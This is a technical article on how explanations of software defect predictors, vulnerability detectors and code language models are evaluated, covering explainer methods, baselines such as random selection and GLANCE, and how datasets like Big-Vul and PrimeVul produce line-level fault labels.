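# Evaluating explanations of defect, vulnerability and code models: baselines, datasets and metrics

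## Software engineering models, their explanations, and what an evaluation can test

Developers now use machine-learning models in most stages of software development. Some models predict which files or code changes contain defects, some flag functions that an attacker could exploit, and large language models write, summarise and review code. Many of these models give an answer without a reason. A developer who learns that a function has a vulnerability score of 0.90 still has to find the vulnerability or decide that there is none.

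Explanation methods, or explainers, are meant to fill that gap by explaining the output of a model, called the target model. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 studies of such explanations across 23 software engineering tasks. The two largest groups were defect prediction, with 19 studies, and vulnerability detection, with 14. Program synthesis had seven, code summarisation three and code review two. Cao and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate the explanations.

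### The target models

A file-level defect predictor uses a table in which each row is a file in one release and each column is a software metric, and it returns the probability that a file is defective. In *An Empirical Study of Model-Agnostic Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*, Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues used 32 releases of nine open-source systems, with 65 metrics per file. Of these metrics, 54 describe the code (such as its length, its complexity and how many other classes it depends on), five describe the development process (such as commits, lines added and active developers) and six describe who owns the file. The model classifies a file as defective if the probability is above 0.5. Because the model's input doesn't include the source code, an explanation of the model can identify a metric but not a faulty line.

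Commit-level, or just-in-time, predictors score a single code change before it goes live. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of them at Meta. The older models were logistic regressions over measures such as the number of review comments and the author's experience with that part of the codebase. The newer one is a fine-tuned Llama 3 language model that takes the change itself as input and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. The risk score is derived from the raw scores behind that token. About two changes in a thousand cause an outage. Holding back the riskiest 10% of changes catches over 40% of outages, but only roughly one in every hundred or so held changes would cause one, so engineers have good reason to ask why their change was held back.

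Vulnerability detectors take code and return the probability that it is vulnerable. Some process the code as a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that accept 510 tokens of a function and drop the rest, and 426 of the vulnerable test functions exceeded that limit. Code past the limit cannot affect the prediction, so an accurate explanation of the model's behaviour cannot include a vulnerability located there.

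Other detectors first turn the code into a graph whose nodes are statements or pieces of syntax. Its edges show which statements can run after others and which use values that others computed. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied three detectors that take tokens as input and four that take graphs. Some of the seven take a whole function. Others take a slice, meaning the statements, possibly from several functions, that have a data or control dependence on a risky operation such as a system call.

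A language model that writes, summarises or reviews code has no single output score to explain, because it returns text in which each token has its own probability. The person running an explainer must first choose which token, or which property of the whole text, to explain. Single tokens of a long prompt also mean little to a reader, so *FeatureSHAP*, the method in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), works with whole concepts in the input.

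### How the explainers work

Most explainers in this field produce attributions, which score each part of the input (a metric, token, line or graph node) by its contribution to the output. They are usually local, meaning they explain one prediction. A global explanation, such as a ranking of the metrics that matter most across all files, can be misleading about a particular file. Jiarpakdee and colleagues found that a metric could rank first for one file and 21st for another.

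Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method makes many altered copies of the input, by dropping random words from a text or, for a defect predictor, by drawing new metric values around those of the file. It runs the target model on every copy and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

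$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the target model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared difference between $f$ and $g$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness to the input $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

Jiarpakdee and colleagues show the result for NotifyBuilder.java, a file in Apache Camel that their model rated 74% likely to be defective. LIME gave a supporting score of 0.75 to the file's dependence on more than five classes, 0.6 to its having more than 24 comment lines, and 0.5 to its declaring more than five public methods. Having two or fewer major developers scored 0.77 against the prediction. These scores are coefficients of the local model and need not add up to 0.74.

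SHAP does produce scores that add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average output of the model, the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the input. Feature values then become known one at a time, and each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

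$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The exact sum soon becomes impractical to compute as the number of features grows. Jiarpakdee and colleagues kept at most 27 metrics after removing strongly correlated ones, and 27 metrics have about 134 million subsets. In practice, SHAP tools estimate the values, for instance by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of subsets.

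*Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) describes BreakDown, which also divides the difference between the average prediction and the file's prediction among the metrics, but uses only one ordering of them. BreakDown sets each metric in turn to the file's value throughout the training data and finds the one that changes the average prediction most. It credits that metric with the change, keeps it fixed at the file's value, and repeats the search with the remaining metrics.

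An invented example shows how much SHAP and BreakDown can differ. Suppose the average prediction is 0.10. Knowing only a file's size raises it to 0.30, knowing only its number of authors raises it to 0.20, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. Size adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.35. The number of authors gets 0.25 in the same way. BreakDown takes size first, so it gives size 0.20 and the number of authors the remaining 0.40. Both explanations add up to 0.60, but size ranks higher in SHAP and the number of authors ranks higher in BreakDown. Staniak and Biecek note that the two methods agree exactly when the model is additive, that is, when features do not interact.

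Gradient methods need access to the inside of the target model. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of those numbers changes. The simplest variant multiplies the gradient by the input value. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as an all-zero input, to the real input $x$:

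$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues (2023) object in *Explainable AI for SE* that the path from the baseline to $x$ is unnatural for code, because a point halfway between a zero token and `free` is not a piece of any program.

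Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, since a transformer (the architecture behind CodeBERT and the large language models) already computes them. For each token, the network calculates how much weight to give every other token when it updates that token's representation. An explainer collects these weights from one layer. Pintore and colleagues sum them over the layer's parallel attention heads, then sum the token scores in each line. Liu and colleagues average over the heads, then over the tokens in each line. The two methods can rank lines differently. A line of 30 tokens scoring 0.01 each ranks above a line of five tokens scoring 0.04 each under a sum (0.30 to 0.20), but below it under an average (0.01 to 0.04).

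Researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text models often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Attention weights also don't show whether a heavily weighted line raised or lowered the risk score.

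*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) explains models that take graphs as input. It learns a mask that gives every edge of the input graph a value between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the edge and 1 keeps it. Gradient descent tunes these values so that the target model still gives its original prediction on the masked graph, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The method then drops edges with low values, leaving a small subgraph that the user can trace back to statements in the code.

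Written reasoning is text in which a language model gives reasons for an answer, either along with the answer or when asked later. Unlike the explanations above, this text is itself a model output, and no calculation ties its sentences to the computation that produced the answer. Liu and colleagues decided against free-form rationales at Meta because they feared hallucinations and false claims.

### What a developer sees

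Cao and colleagues sort explanations into five formats: numbers, text, visualisations, source code and rules. Explanations of defect predictors are typically ranked lists of metrics with scores, often drawn as bar charts. They can also be rules, such as the condition on class dependencies for NotifyBuilder.java. Explanations of vulnerability detectors highlight tokens or lines. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also describe explainers that produce source code, by deleting statements from a program until they reach a minimal version for which the model still gives the same output. Language models produce explanations in prose.

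The format of an explanation limits how it can be checked. If the explanation highlights lines of code, an evaluator can count how many of them match the lines of a known fault. A metric such as "more than 24 comment lines" does not identify particular lines, so it cannot be checked this way. If the explanation is a paragraph of prose, somebody has to judge whether it describes the right fault.

### Faithful, correct, useful

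A good explanation can be faithful to the model, correct about the code, or useful to people, and studies seldom test all three. A faithful explanation reflects what actually drove the target model's output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model's behaviour on a particular input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts it with what a human would do given the same input. Faithfulness does not depend on the real fault in the code, but correctness does. A correct explanation points to the lines, or states the condition, that make the defect possible. A useful explanation helps people, for example by letting a developer find the fault sooner or dismiss a false alarm with good reason.

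An explanation can be faithful to a model's prediction and still be wrong about the defect. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which CodeBERT gave a short C function with a memory leak a probability of 0.9493 of being vulnerable. When Rahman and colleagues renamed the variables without changing what the function does, the probability fell to 0.2270. The leak came from the function's use of `av_malloc` and `av_freep`, which allocate and release memory, and the renaming left those calls unchanged. An explainer that highlighted the old names `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` would be faithful to the first prediction but would give the developer no correct information about the leak.

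Even here, faithfulness needs care, because how much a name contributed depends partly on what replaces it. Rahman and colleagues took their new names from those common in the non-vulnerable training functions. On Big-Vul, a dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities mined from fixing commits, random renaming lowered CodeBERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.36 to 0.32. Using names from the five most frequent in the opposite class lowered it to 0.21.

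*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) notes that graph-based detectors avoid this problem if they replace every name with a symbol such as VAR1. They can still learn other false cues. The problem also extends well beyond CodeBERT. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports high vulnerability-detection scores for a simple classifier that used only word counts. When a detector can score well this way, a faithful explanation of its predictions may well be wrong about the bug.

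The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. If a language model wrote the explanation for CodeBERT's prediction, it could describe the leak correctly, and perhaps usefully, while misinforming the developer about why CodeBERT flagged the code.

When an explanation misses the fault, it can be hard to tell why. Cheng and colleagues describe a vulnerable function in the network tool tcpdump that the detector Reveal flagged correctly. The fix changed a bounds check on line 13, but none of five explainers marked that line. The explainers may have failed to identify what Reveal used, or Reveal may have based its correct prediction on something else, which some of them identified accurately. Comparing the explanations with the fixed line cannot show which happened.

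A correct explanation is not necessarily useful either. At Meta, Liu and colleagues asked engineers to mark the lines that had caused real outages, then checked whether the attention-based highlights covered them. The top two hunks (blocks of adjacent changes) included a marked line in 53.85% of cases, and an engineer had to read 26.28% of the change on average. Highlighting the top three files raised coverage to 92.30%, but engineers then had to read 78.61% of the change, which saved them little reading. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the highlights are faithful. When Meta added the highlights to its review tool, 48 of 55 responses were negative. The respondents selected themselves, so this figure does not measure general opinion, but they specifically complained that the tool highlighted test files, generated code and boilerplate.

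An explanation's usefulness also depends on who uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Those words have nothing to do with religion, but someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier needs to know that it relies on them. Similarly, highlighting `nbits` wastes the time of the developer who has to fix the leak but helps whoever maintains the detector.

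### A 20-line example

An invented 20-line function serves as a common example for the different metrics. A vulnerability detector gives it a score of 0.90, and the dataset labels lines 8 and 14 as faulty. An explainer scores every line for its contribution to the detector's output. Its five highest-scoring lines, in order of line number, are 3, 8, 9, 15 and 17.

To test faithfulness, one changes the function and checks how the detector's output changes from 0.90, which requires the detector but no labels. A correctness test uses the labels and doesn't require the detector, and neither test involves a developer.

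## Baselines: what an explanation method is compared with

An explanation's score means little without a trivial method's score on the same test. Cao and colleagues found that about 60% of the 108 papers they reviewed, published between 2012 and 2024, compared the explainer with no baseline at all, and only about 8% compared it with more than four. Baselines also vary from paper to paper. Eight of the 14 vulnerability-detection papers used at least two baselines, but only two papers had any in common.

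Missing code is part of the reason. About 68% of the papers provide an accessible replication package. For the rest, researchers have to reimplement the older method to compare against it, and two implementations of the same method may give different results. Test data also vary, with 36 papers (33%) using an existing benchmark and 28.7% creating their own.

About 32% of the papers relied only on anecdotes, such as a few chosen examples, or on user studies. Another 43 papers measured the quality of explanations, using more than 30 different metrics in total. Cao and colleagues group the main metrics by the property each is meant to capture. They use "correctness" to mean faithfulness to the model, and they place agreement with known faults under "coherence". The last column shows the number of papers they list for each property, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

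| Property | What it covers | Main metrics | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the target model | Percentage consistency, positive classification rate, statistical tests, distances, $R^2$, rank-biased overlap | 8 |
| Consistency | Same explanation on repeated runs | Statistical tests | 3 |
| Continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs | Dice and Jaccard similarity | 2 |
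| Contrastivity | Different explanations for different predictions | Percentage of unique explanations | 2 |
| Compactness | Size of the explanation | Reduction ratio, number of rules | 5 |
| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge | Text overlap, precision and recall, ranking scores, statistical tests | 20 |

More than twice as many papers checked explanations against prior knowledge as against the model's behaviour. The count of eight papers that checked against the model's behaviour may be too high, because it includes the use of rank-biased overlap. This metric measures how closely the ranked lists of different explainers match, and two explainers can match closely while both are wrong about the model.

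Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, had reviewed 24 earlier papers and found much the same. Many skipped evaluation and only showed a visualisation. Twenty listed improvement as a goal, but some of these counted merely having an explanation as the improvement.

A later survey also found little validation of faithfulness. Le and Le, in *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, searched three digital libraries in January 2026 and kept 59 studies. Of these, 16 partly validated the faithfulness of their explanations with a causal test, 43 did not do so at all, and none did so fully. Partial validation was less common in studies of language models (4 of 37) than in the others (12 of 22). At least one of the 59 was itself a survey and had no explainer of its own to validate. The three reviews chose papers by different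 rules, so their figures do not form a trend.

The same is true outside software engineering. Dembinsky et al. (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications on explainable AI into 41 groups. With so many metrics, a researcher can often find one on which a new method does well. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, reports that authors tend to select metrics that confirm their claims. Choosing a baseline in advance makes this kind of selection harder.

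### Random selection and the best possible score

Cheng and colleagues compared every explainer with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is a random baseline that ignores the model and picks the same number of tokens or graph nodes as the explainer. They averaged its score over five draws for each code sample. The upper one, which they call Expectation, is the score of an explainer whose picks all fall on labelled lines. It can be far below 100% because the labelled lines may contain more tokens than the explainer picks.

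For lines, both reference points take only a short calculation. Suppose a function has $n$ lines, the dataset labels $m$ of them as faulty, and the explainer picks $k$. Random picks have an expected recall (the share of labelled lines found) of $k/n$ and an expected precision (the share of picks that are labelled) of $m/n$. The chance that they include at least one labelled line is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

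No explainer can have a recall above $\min(k,m)/m$ or a precision above $\min(k,m)/k$.

In the 20-line example, $n$ is 20, $m$ is 2 and $k$ is 5. Five random lines have an expected recall of 0.25 and an expected precision of 0.10. They have a 45% chance ($1 - 8568/15504$) of including at least one of the two labelled lines and a 5% chance of including both. The highest possible precision is 2/5, because only two lines are labelled.

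The explainer picked lines 3, 8, 9, 15 and 17, so it found line 8 and missed line 14. Its recall of 0.50 looks respectable and its precision of 0.20 looks poor, although both describe the same result. They agree once one measures how far the score lies along the way from chance to the ceiling:

$$\frac{0.50-0.25}{1-0.25} = \frac{0.20-0.10}{0.40-0.10} = 0.33$$

Under a top-5 rule, this explanation counts as a hit, but that is weak evidence because 45% of random selections would do at least as well. Testing more functions would give stronger evidence. If the explainer had an average recall of 0.50 over 100 functions like this one, the result would be very unlikely to be due to luck, because random selection would average between 0.19 and 0.31 in about 95% of such experiments.

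The chance level depends heavily on function length. Picking five lines at random finds at least one of two labelled lines 89% of the time in an eight-line function, but only 5% of the time in a 200-line function. A high top-5 hit rate on a dataset of short functions may therefore be very weak evidence that the explainer works well.

Random picks also have to use the same unit as the explainer. Suppose the 20-line function has 200 tokens and the two faulty lines have 20 tokens each. Five random tokens then include one from a faulty line 68% of the time, while five random lines include a faulty line 45% of the time. *Beep* (2021), which presents a model that predicts buggy tokens, reports a median of 38 tokens per buggy method and five per buggy line in one of its three benchmarks. In a method with these realistic sizes, five random tokens include one from the buggy line 53% of the time.

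One of Cheng and colleagues' results would look like a complete failure without both reference points. They used SHAP to explain a token-based detector on Big-Vul and measured how many of the tokens in the lines changed by the fix were among the seven highest-scoring ones. SHAP covered 9% of them, compared with 5% for random picks and a ceiling of 30%. It was better than chance, but only about a sixth of the way from chance to the ceiling.

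A random baseline has to mark as many lines as the explainer. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) compares a LIME-based method, LINE-DP, with six alternatives on 32 releases of nine Apache systems. A logistic regression predicts from a file's tokens whether the file is defective. LIME then finds the 20 tokens that raise the prediction most, and LINE-DP marks every line that contains any of them. When the training and test files came from the same release, LINE-DP found a median of 61% of the defective lines, and its recall was 260% higher than that of random guessing.

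That comparison makes LINE-DP look better than it is. The random version gave tokens random scores and marked far fewer lines than LINE-DP, whose false alarm rate was 298% higher. LINE-DP wrongly marked 47% of the clean lines, and since only 1% to 3% of the lines in a file are defective, it marked nearly half of all the code. Marking 47% of the lines at random would find about 47% of the defective ones, so LINE-DP's 61% is a relative gain of about 30%.

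For a fairer test with a fixed reading budget, the study also ranked the lines and counted how many defective ones were in the first 20%. LINE-DP found 27% of all defective lines there within releases, and 26% when it trained on one release and tested on the next. A random fifth of the lines would contain 20% on average. The table shows how many more defective lines LINE-DP found than each alternative in the first 20%.

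| Alternative | Same release | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 53% more | 42% more |
| PMD (static analysis) | 46% more | 22% more |
| ErrorProne (static analysis) | 18% more | 17% more |
| Unusual code (n-gram entropy) | 91% more | 68% more |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 22% more | 19% more |
| Random forest importances | 11% more | 17% more |

### Other explainers and attention weights

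An explainer that outscores the others in a comparison may still be poor. Some of the explainers that Cheng and colleagues tested scored below random selection.

Beating a baseline can also mean little because of the metric used. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe PyExplainer, which explains commit-level defect predictions and replaces LIME's random altered copies with more carefully generated ones. It scored higher than LIME on the consistency and uniqueness of its explanations. But an explainer that named features at random would score close to 100% for uniqueness, because hardly any two of its explanations would be alike. A higher uniqueness score than LIME's is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

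Researchers often choose baselines for convenience. *Which LIME should I trust?* found that those who compare their method with earlier LIME variants often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because their code is available. For a fair comparison, both explainers should also run the target model the same number of times. LIME's estimates become more stable as it makes more altered copies of the input, so a new method can look better simply because it ran the model more times.

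Attention weights are a useful baseline because they take little compute to obtain, so an explainer that has to run the target model thousands of times for one function should do better. The comparison needs an independent measure, such as how much the output changes when the highlighted code is removed. SIVAND deletes parts of a program for as long as the prediction stays the same. According to Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues, its results for a transformer were checked by comparing them with attention scores. Since researchers dispute whether attention explains predictions at all, a close match does not validate either method.

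### Interpretable models, simple rules and static analysis

The coefficients of a logistic regression already show which inputs raise the prediction and by how much, so an explainer for such a model has to offer something more. The LINE-DP experiment used LIME to explain a logistic regression, and LIME found more defective lines in the first 20% of lines than the 20 largest coefficients did. But the regression coefficients scored 9% higher within releases on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and takes both missed lines and false alarms into account. LINE-DP's median on this measure was only 0.05.

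This baseline was weaker than it had to be because it used the same 20 tokens for every file, and many files may contain few of them. Multiplying each token's coefficient by its value in the file gives its exact contribution to the log-odds, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its inputs. This is also a local explanation, and it needs no altered copies of the file. None of the six alternatives used it, so the experiment does not show that LIME was worth the extra computation.

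An interpretable model can also make the explainer unnecessary if it predicts as well as an opaque one. The study compared five kinds of classifier, including a random forest and a neural network, and logistic regression was the best at identifying defective files. Replacing the opaque model is realistic for predictors that work from metrics or token counts, but less so for detectors that have to follow how data moves through a function.

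Simple rules take even less computation, such as picking the longest lines or the lines with the most function calls. For a defect predictor that uses metrics, the rule could be to always name file size as the cause. The longest-line rule is especially useful for checking methods that score each line by summing the attention on its tokens, as Pintore and colleagues do, because that sum would rank lines purely by length if every token had the same weight. If an explainer finds no more faulty lines than this rule, its success may be due to line length alone.

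Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Code-line-level Bugginess Identification*, turned this idea into a baseline called GLANCE, which favours complex lines and control statements such as conditions and loops. They argue that earlier work had neglected these easily measured traits, and they recommend comparing every new line-level method with GLANCE. Their code includes three versions of GLANCE, two static analysis tools, two n-gram models, five interpretable models and LINE-DP, along with results for 19 projects, so researchers have little reason to test a new explainer without a baseline.

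*Beep* uses a trained model in a similar role. Its machine-learning baseline is a random forest given only four features of each token: its position in the method, its length, the type of statement it belongs to and the number of words in its name. These features don't identify the variable or function the token refers to. A method that cannot beat this baseline has probably learned where bugs tend to occur but little about what makes code buggy.

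N-gram entropy measures how surprising each token is given the tokens before it, on the theory that buggy code looks unusual. In the LINE-DP experiment, it was the weakest of the alternatives for ranking lines.

Static analysis tools such as PMD and ErrorProne flag code that breaks fixed rules, and many developers already use them. Beating them would show that an explainer offers a team something beyond its existing tools. LINE-DP's lead over ErrorProne was modest, and ErrorProne was at a disadvantage because it does not rank its warnings, so the study took them in the order of the lines in the file. Total counts also don't show whether two methods find the same faults. An explainer that finds fewer faults than PMD might still be worth having if PMD misses most of them. These comparisons don't measure faithfulness, because static analysis tools don't use the target model.

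### Localisers trained on line labels

LINE-DP ranks lines using a model trained only on file-level labels. The obvious baseline is a localiser, a model trained directly on labelled lines or tokens. A practical argument against using one in 2020 was that training a logistic regression on the individual lines of the smallest dataset, which had 259,617 lines, took more than two days.

That argument is now much weaker. *Boosting Code line level Defect Prediction with Spectrum Information and Causality Analysis* presents SOUND, which uses the labels of past defective lines to estimate how much each token contributes to defects. SOUND significantly outperformed existing line-level methods on 142 releases of 19 projects. Researchers have also built deep-learning localisers, and *An Empirical Study on Line Level Software Defect Prediction* (2026) aims to provide the first systematic comparison of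 them.

A team that only wants to find faulty lines should use whichever method finds the most, which may well be a localiser if the team has good line labels to train it on. An explainer that finds nearly as many without line labels would still be valuable for projects that have none. The comparison should use later releases or other projects, because a localiser can learn the labelling habits in its training data. Finding fewer faulty lines than a localiser would not make an explainer's explanations unfaithful, because the localiser does not explain the target model.

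### Guesses from a language model

A language model can read a function and the detector's prediction, then guess which lines led to that prediction. The language model has no access to the detector's computation, so its guess reflects what usually looks suspicious in code.

A strong language model may beat the explainer at picking the faulty lines simply by recognising the bug, whose public fix may even have been in its training data. On a test of faithfulness, the explainer should do better because it has information from the detector that the guesser lacks. For the function with the memory leak, the guesser would probably pick the memory calls rather than the variable names that influenced CodeBERT's prediction. An explainer that is no better than the guesser at predicting how the detector reacts to changes gives the developer no information specific to the detector.

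### The same explainer on a model with random weights

Another check is to replace the detector's learned weights with random numbers and run the same explainer on the same function again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the detector learned in training.

In the 20-line example, suppose the explainer picked lines 3, 8, 9, 12 and 15 for the randomised detector. Four of these would match its five picks for the trained detector, whereas two random sets of five lines share 1.25 lines on average. The hit on line 8 would then be no evidence that the trained detector had responded to the fault. Something in the code itself, such as long lines, might be producing the ranking.

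Passing the check proves little, because random picks change on every run and would pass too. LIME has a milder form of the same problem, since it draws new altered copies of the input on each run and its explanation can change even when the model does not. The explanations for the trained and randomised models therefore have to differ clearly more than explanations from repeated runs on the trained model. Cao and colleagues do not include the check in their list of main metrics.

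Cheng and colleagues made a smaller change to the model by retraining detectors on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from SARD, a public collection of vulnerable test programs. Both functions in a pair had the same number of lines and differed mainly in the lines that the fix changed. For the comparison, they chose detectors and vulnerability types for which accuracy stayed close to the original detector's. In theory, a detector trained this way should depend more on the changed lines, and a good explainer should point to them more often. Randomizing the weights can only show that an explanation ignores the model's training, but this design also tests whether the explanation changes as expected.

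## Datasets: where the correct answers come from

To check whether an explanation points to the fault, an evaluator has to know where the fault is. Researchers usually infer this from what developers did afterwards, especially the commit that fixed the fault, or from a static analysis tool's warnings. Some instead use test programs with a known flaw, and few ask an expert to mark the fault.

### Defect datasets

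The 32 releases of nine Java systems that Jiarpakdee and colleagues used come from a dataset by Yatish and colleagues. Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021), who reused the dataset in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, describe how such data is usually labelled. Researchers link bug reports to the commits that fixed the bugs. They then count a file as defective in a release if one of those commits changed it and the bug was found within a set period after the release, such as six months. Yatish and colleagues instead labelled files using the releases that developers had recorded as affected by each bug. The share of defective files ranges from 2% in one release of Camel to 33% in one release of Derby.

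These labels can show whether a predictor was right about NotifyBuilder.java, but not whether the file's dependence on more than five classes was a good reason for the prediction, because nobody has labelled the metrics.

Commit-level datasets need a label for every change, which researchers usually get with the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ takes the lines that a fix deleted or changed, finds the earlier commit that last touched each one, and labels that commit as having introduced the defect. If a fix replaces line 40 and somebody last edited that line in March, SZZ labels the March commit, even if that edit only renamed a variable. It cannot trace a fix that only adds lines. The same lookup can also provide line labels for the March commit by marking the lines that the fix later replaced.

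Line-level defect datasets use fixes more directly. For the LINE-DP experiment, researchers took the same 32 releases and marked every line that a later fix changed or deleted. These labels have the same weaknesses as line labels for vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerability datasets

The test programs in SARD come with XML files that mark the line where each flaw takes effect. Juliet, a large set of C and C++ test programs available through SARD, has 253,002 functions, 37% of them vulnerable. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found no wrong labels in a sample of 70, as expected when a generator builds each program around a known flaw. But the code is repetitive. New test cases often differ from old ones only in a constant, a function call or the control flow, and 84% of the functions have a near-copy with the same label. Most of the detectors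 that Cheng and colleagues tested had F1 scores above 90% on SARD and did much worse on real code.

Big-Vul consists of real code from fixes linked in the CVE Details database (a CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability). A function counts as vulnerable if the fix changed it, and every other function in the same files counts as non-vulnerable. Big-Vul includes the fixes, so researchers can use them to label individual lines. In *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021) tested their detector IVDetect on three datasets but could score the statements it highlighted only on Big-Vul.

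The other two datasets were Devign and ReVeal, which label only whole functions, so researchers cannot use those labels to score highlighted lines. Devign's creators searched commit messages for security-related keywords and then checked the commits by hand. Researchers could recover the changed lines from Devign's published commit identifiers, but ReVeal provides neither commit identifiers nor CVE numbers.

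D2A takes its labels from a static analysis tool run on the code before and after bug-fixing commits. A warning that disappears after the fix counts as a real vulnerability. This should work well for labelling lines, because the tool itself reports a location and unrelated edits don't affect the labels. However, over 97% of the warnings belong to the tool's lowest reliability class. Cheng and colleagues left D2A out of their experiments because of its errors.

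Newer datasets filter their labels more strictly. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), PrimeVul combines Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. Some of its functions come in pairs, one vulnerable and one fixed, which share at least 80% of their code. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters in PrimeVul and two similar datasets, ReposVul and R2Vul. PrimeVul keeps only commits that changed a single function. Other filters compare function names with the official CVE description, use a language model to rate how relevant a change is, or confirm the vulnerability with static analysis. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced PrimeVul, found that results on Big-Vul greatly overstated what detectors could do.

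PrimeVul has no line labels, but researchers can derive them. *Learning to Focus* did so for 6,443 pairs by taking the lines that each fix changed. The single-function filter removes commits that changed several functions for different reasons, but it can't remove an unrelated edit inside the remaining function. Manual labelling is an alternative, but *Direction for Detection* (2024) notes that SVEN, a manually labelled dataset, is small and unrepresentative.

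Two other datasets contain more than a label for each function. InterPVD, introduced in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers 769 C and C++ vulnerabilities. It marks both the statements that the fix changed and those where the fault takes effect. Lu and colleagues built a dataset for written explanations. GPT-5 used the fix, the bug reports and the developers' discussions to write a description of the root cause of each of the 4,998 vulnerabilities.

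Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 of these vulnerabilities without seeing GPT-5's text, and they agreed with it every time. GPT-5 had judged the evidence sufficient in all 100 cases, so agreement may be lower on harder ones. Human reviewers examined the other 94 vulnerabilities, resolved 14 and discarded 80. The test set consists of the first 100 and the 14 that reviewers resolved.

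### From a fixing commit to line labels

Most line labels for real vulnerabilities come from a procedure like this:

1. Find the commit that fixed the reported vulnerability.
2. Take the code as it was just before that commit, and label every function that the commit changed as vulnerable.
3. In those functions, label the lines that the commit deleted or modified as faulty.
4. If the commit added lines, find the existing lines that have a data or control dependence on them, and accept those as well.

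The last step is necessary because a line that the fix added doesn't exist in the vulnerable version. Many fixes only add a missing check, and without this step they would have no labelled lines. IVDetect's evaluation used this rule, and Cheng and colleagues followed it when they labelled Big-Vul.

A Linux driver function in the IVDetect paper shows why the rule helps and how loose it is. The driver copies a message from user memory twice, at lines 6 and 13, and another thread can change the message's stated size in between. The fix added a check at lines 17 to 21 that the size hasn't changed. It also changed line 27, where a separate mistake could send too much data back to the user. Step 3 would label only line 27 and miss the main flaw. Step 4 adds statements connected to the new check, including line 23, which passes the command to the device.

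But step 4 can label far too many statements. When a fix adds a check that can exit the function early, every statement after the check is control-dependent on it. If the fix for the 20-line example function had only added such a check after line 4, lines 5 to 20 would all count as acceptable answers, and any five lines would include at least one of them. The IVDetect evaluation counted an explanation as correct if it included just one such statement.

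#### Unrelated edits

Developers often tidy up code in the same commit as a fix. A commit in the compression library zstd changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, rebuilt the old version and made it write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. Only one of the four functions caused the overflow, by storing a value without checking for space. The commit added the missing check to that function and only logging calls to the other three. An explainer that highlighted the code around the new logging calls could get a perfect score for those three functions without finding any fault.

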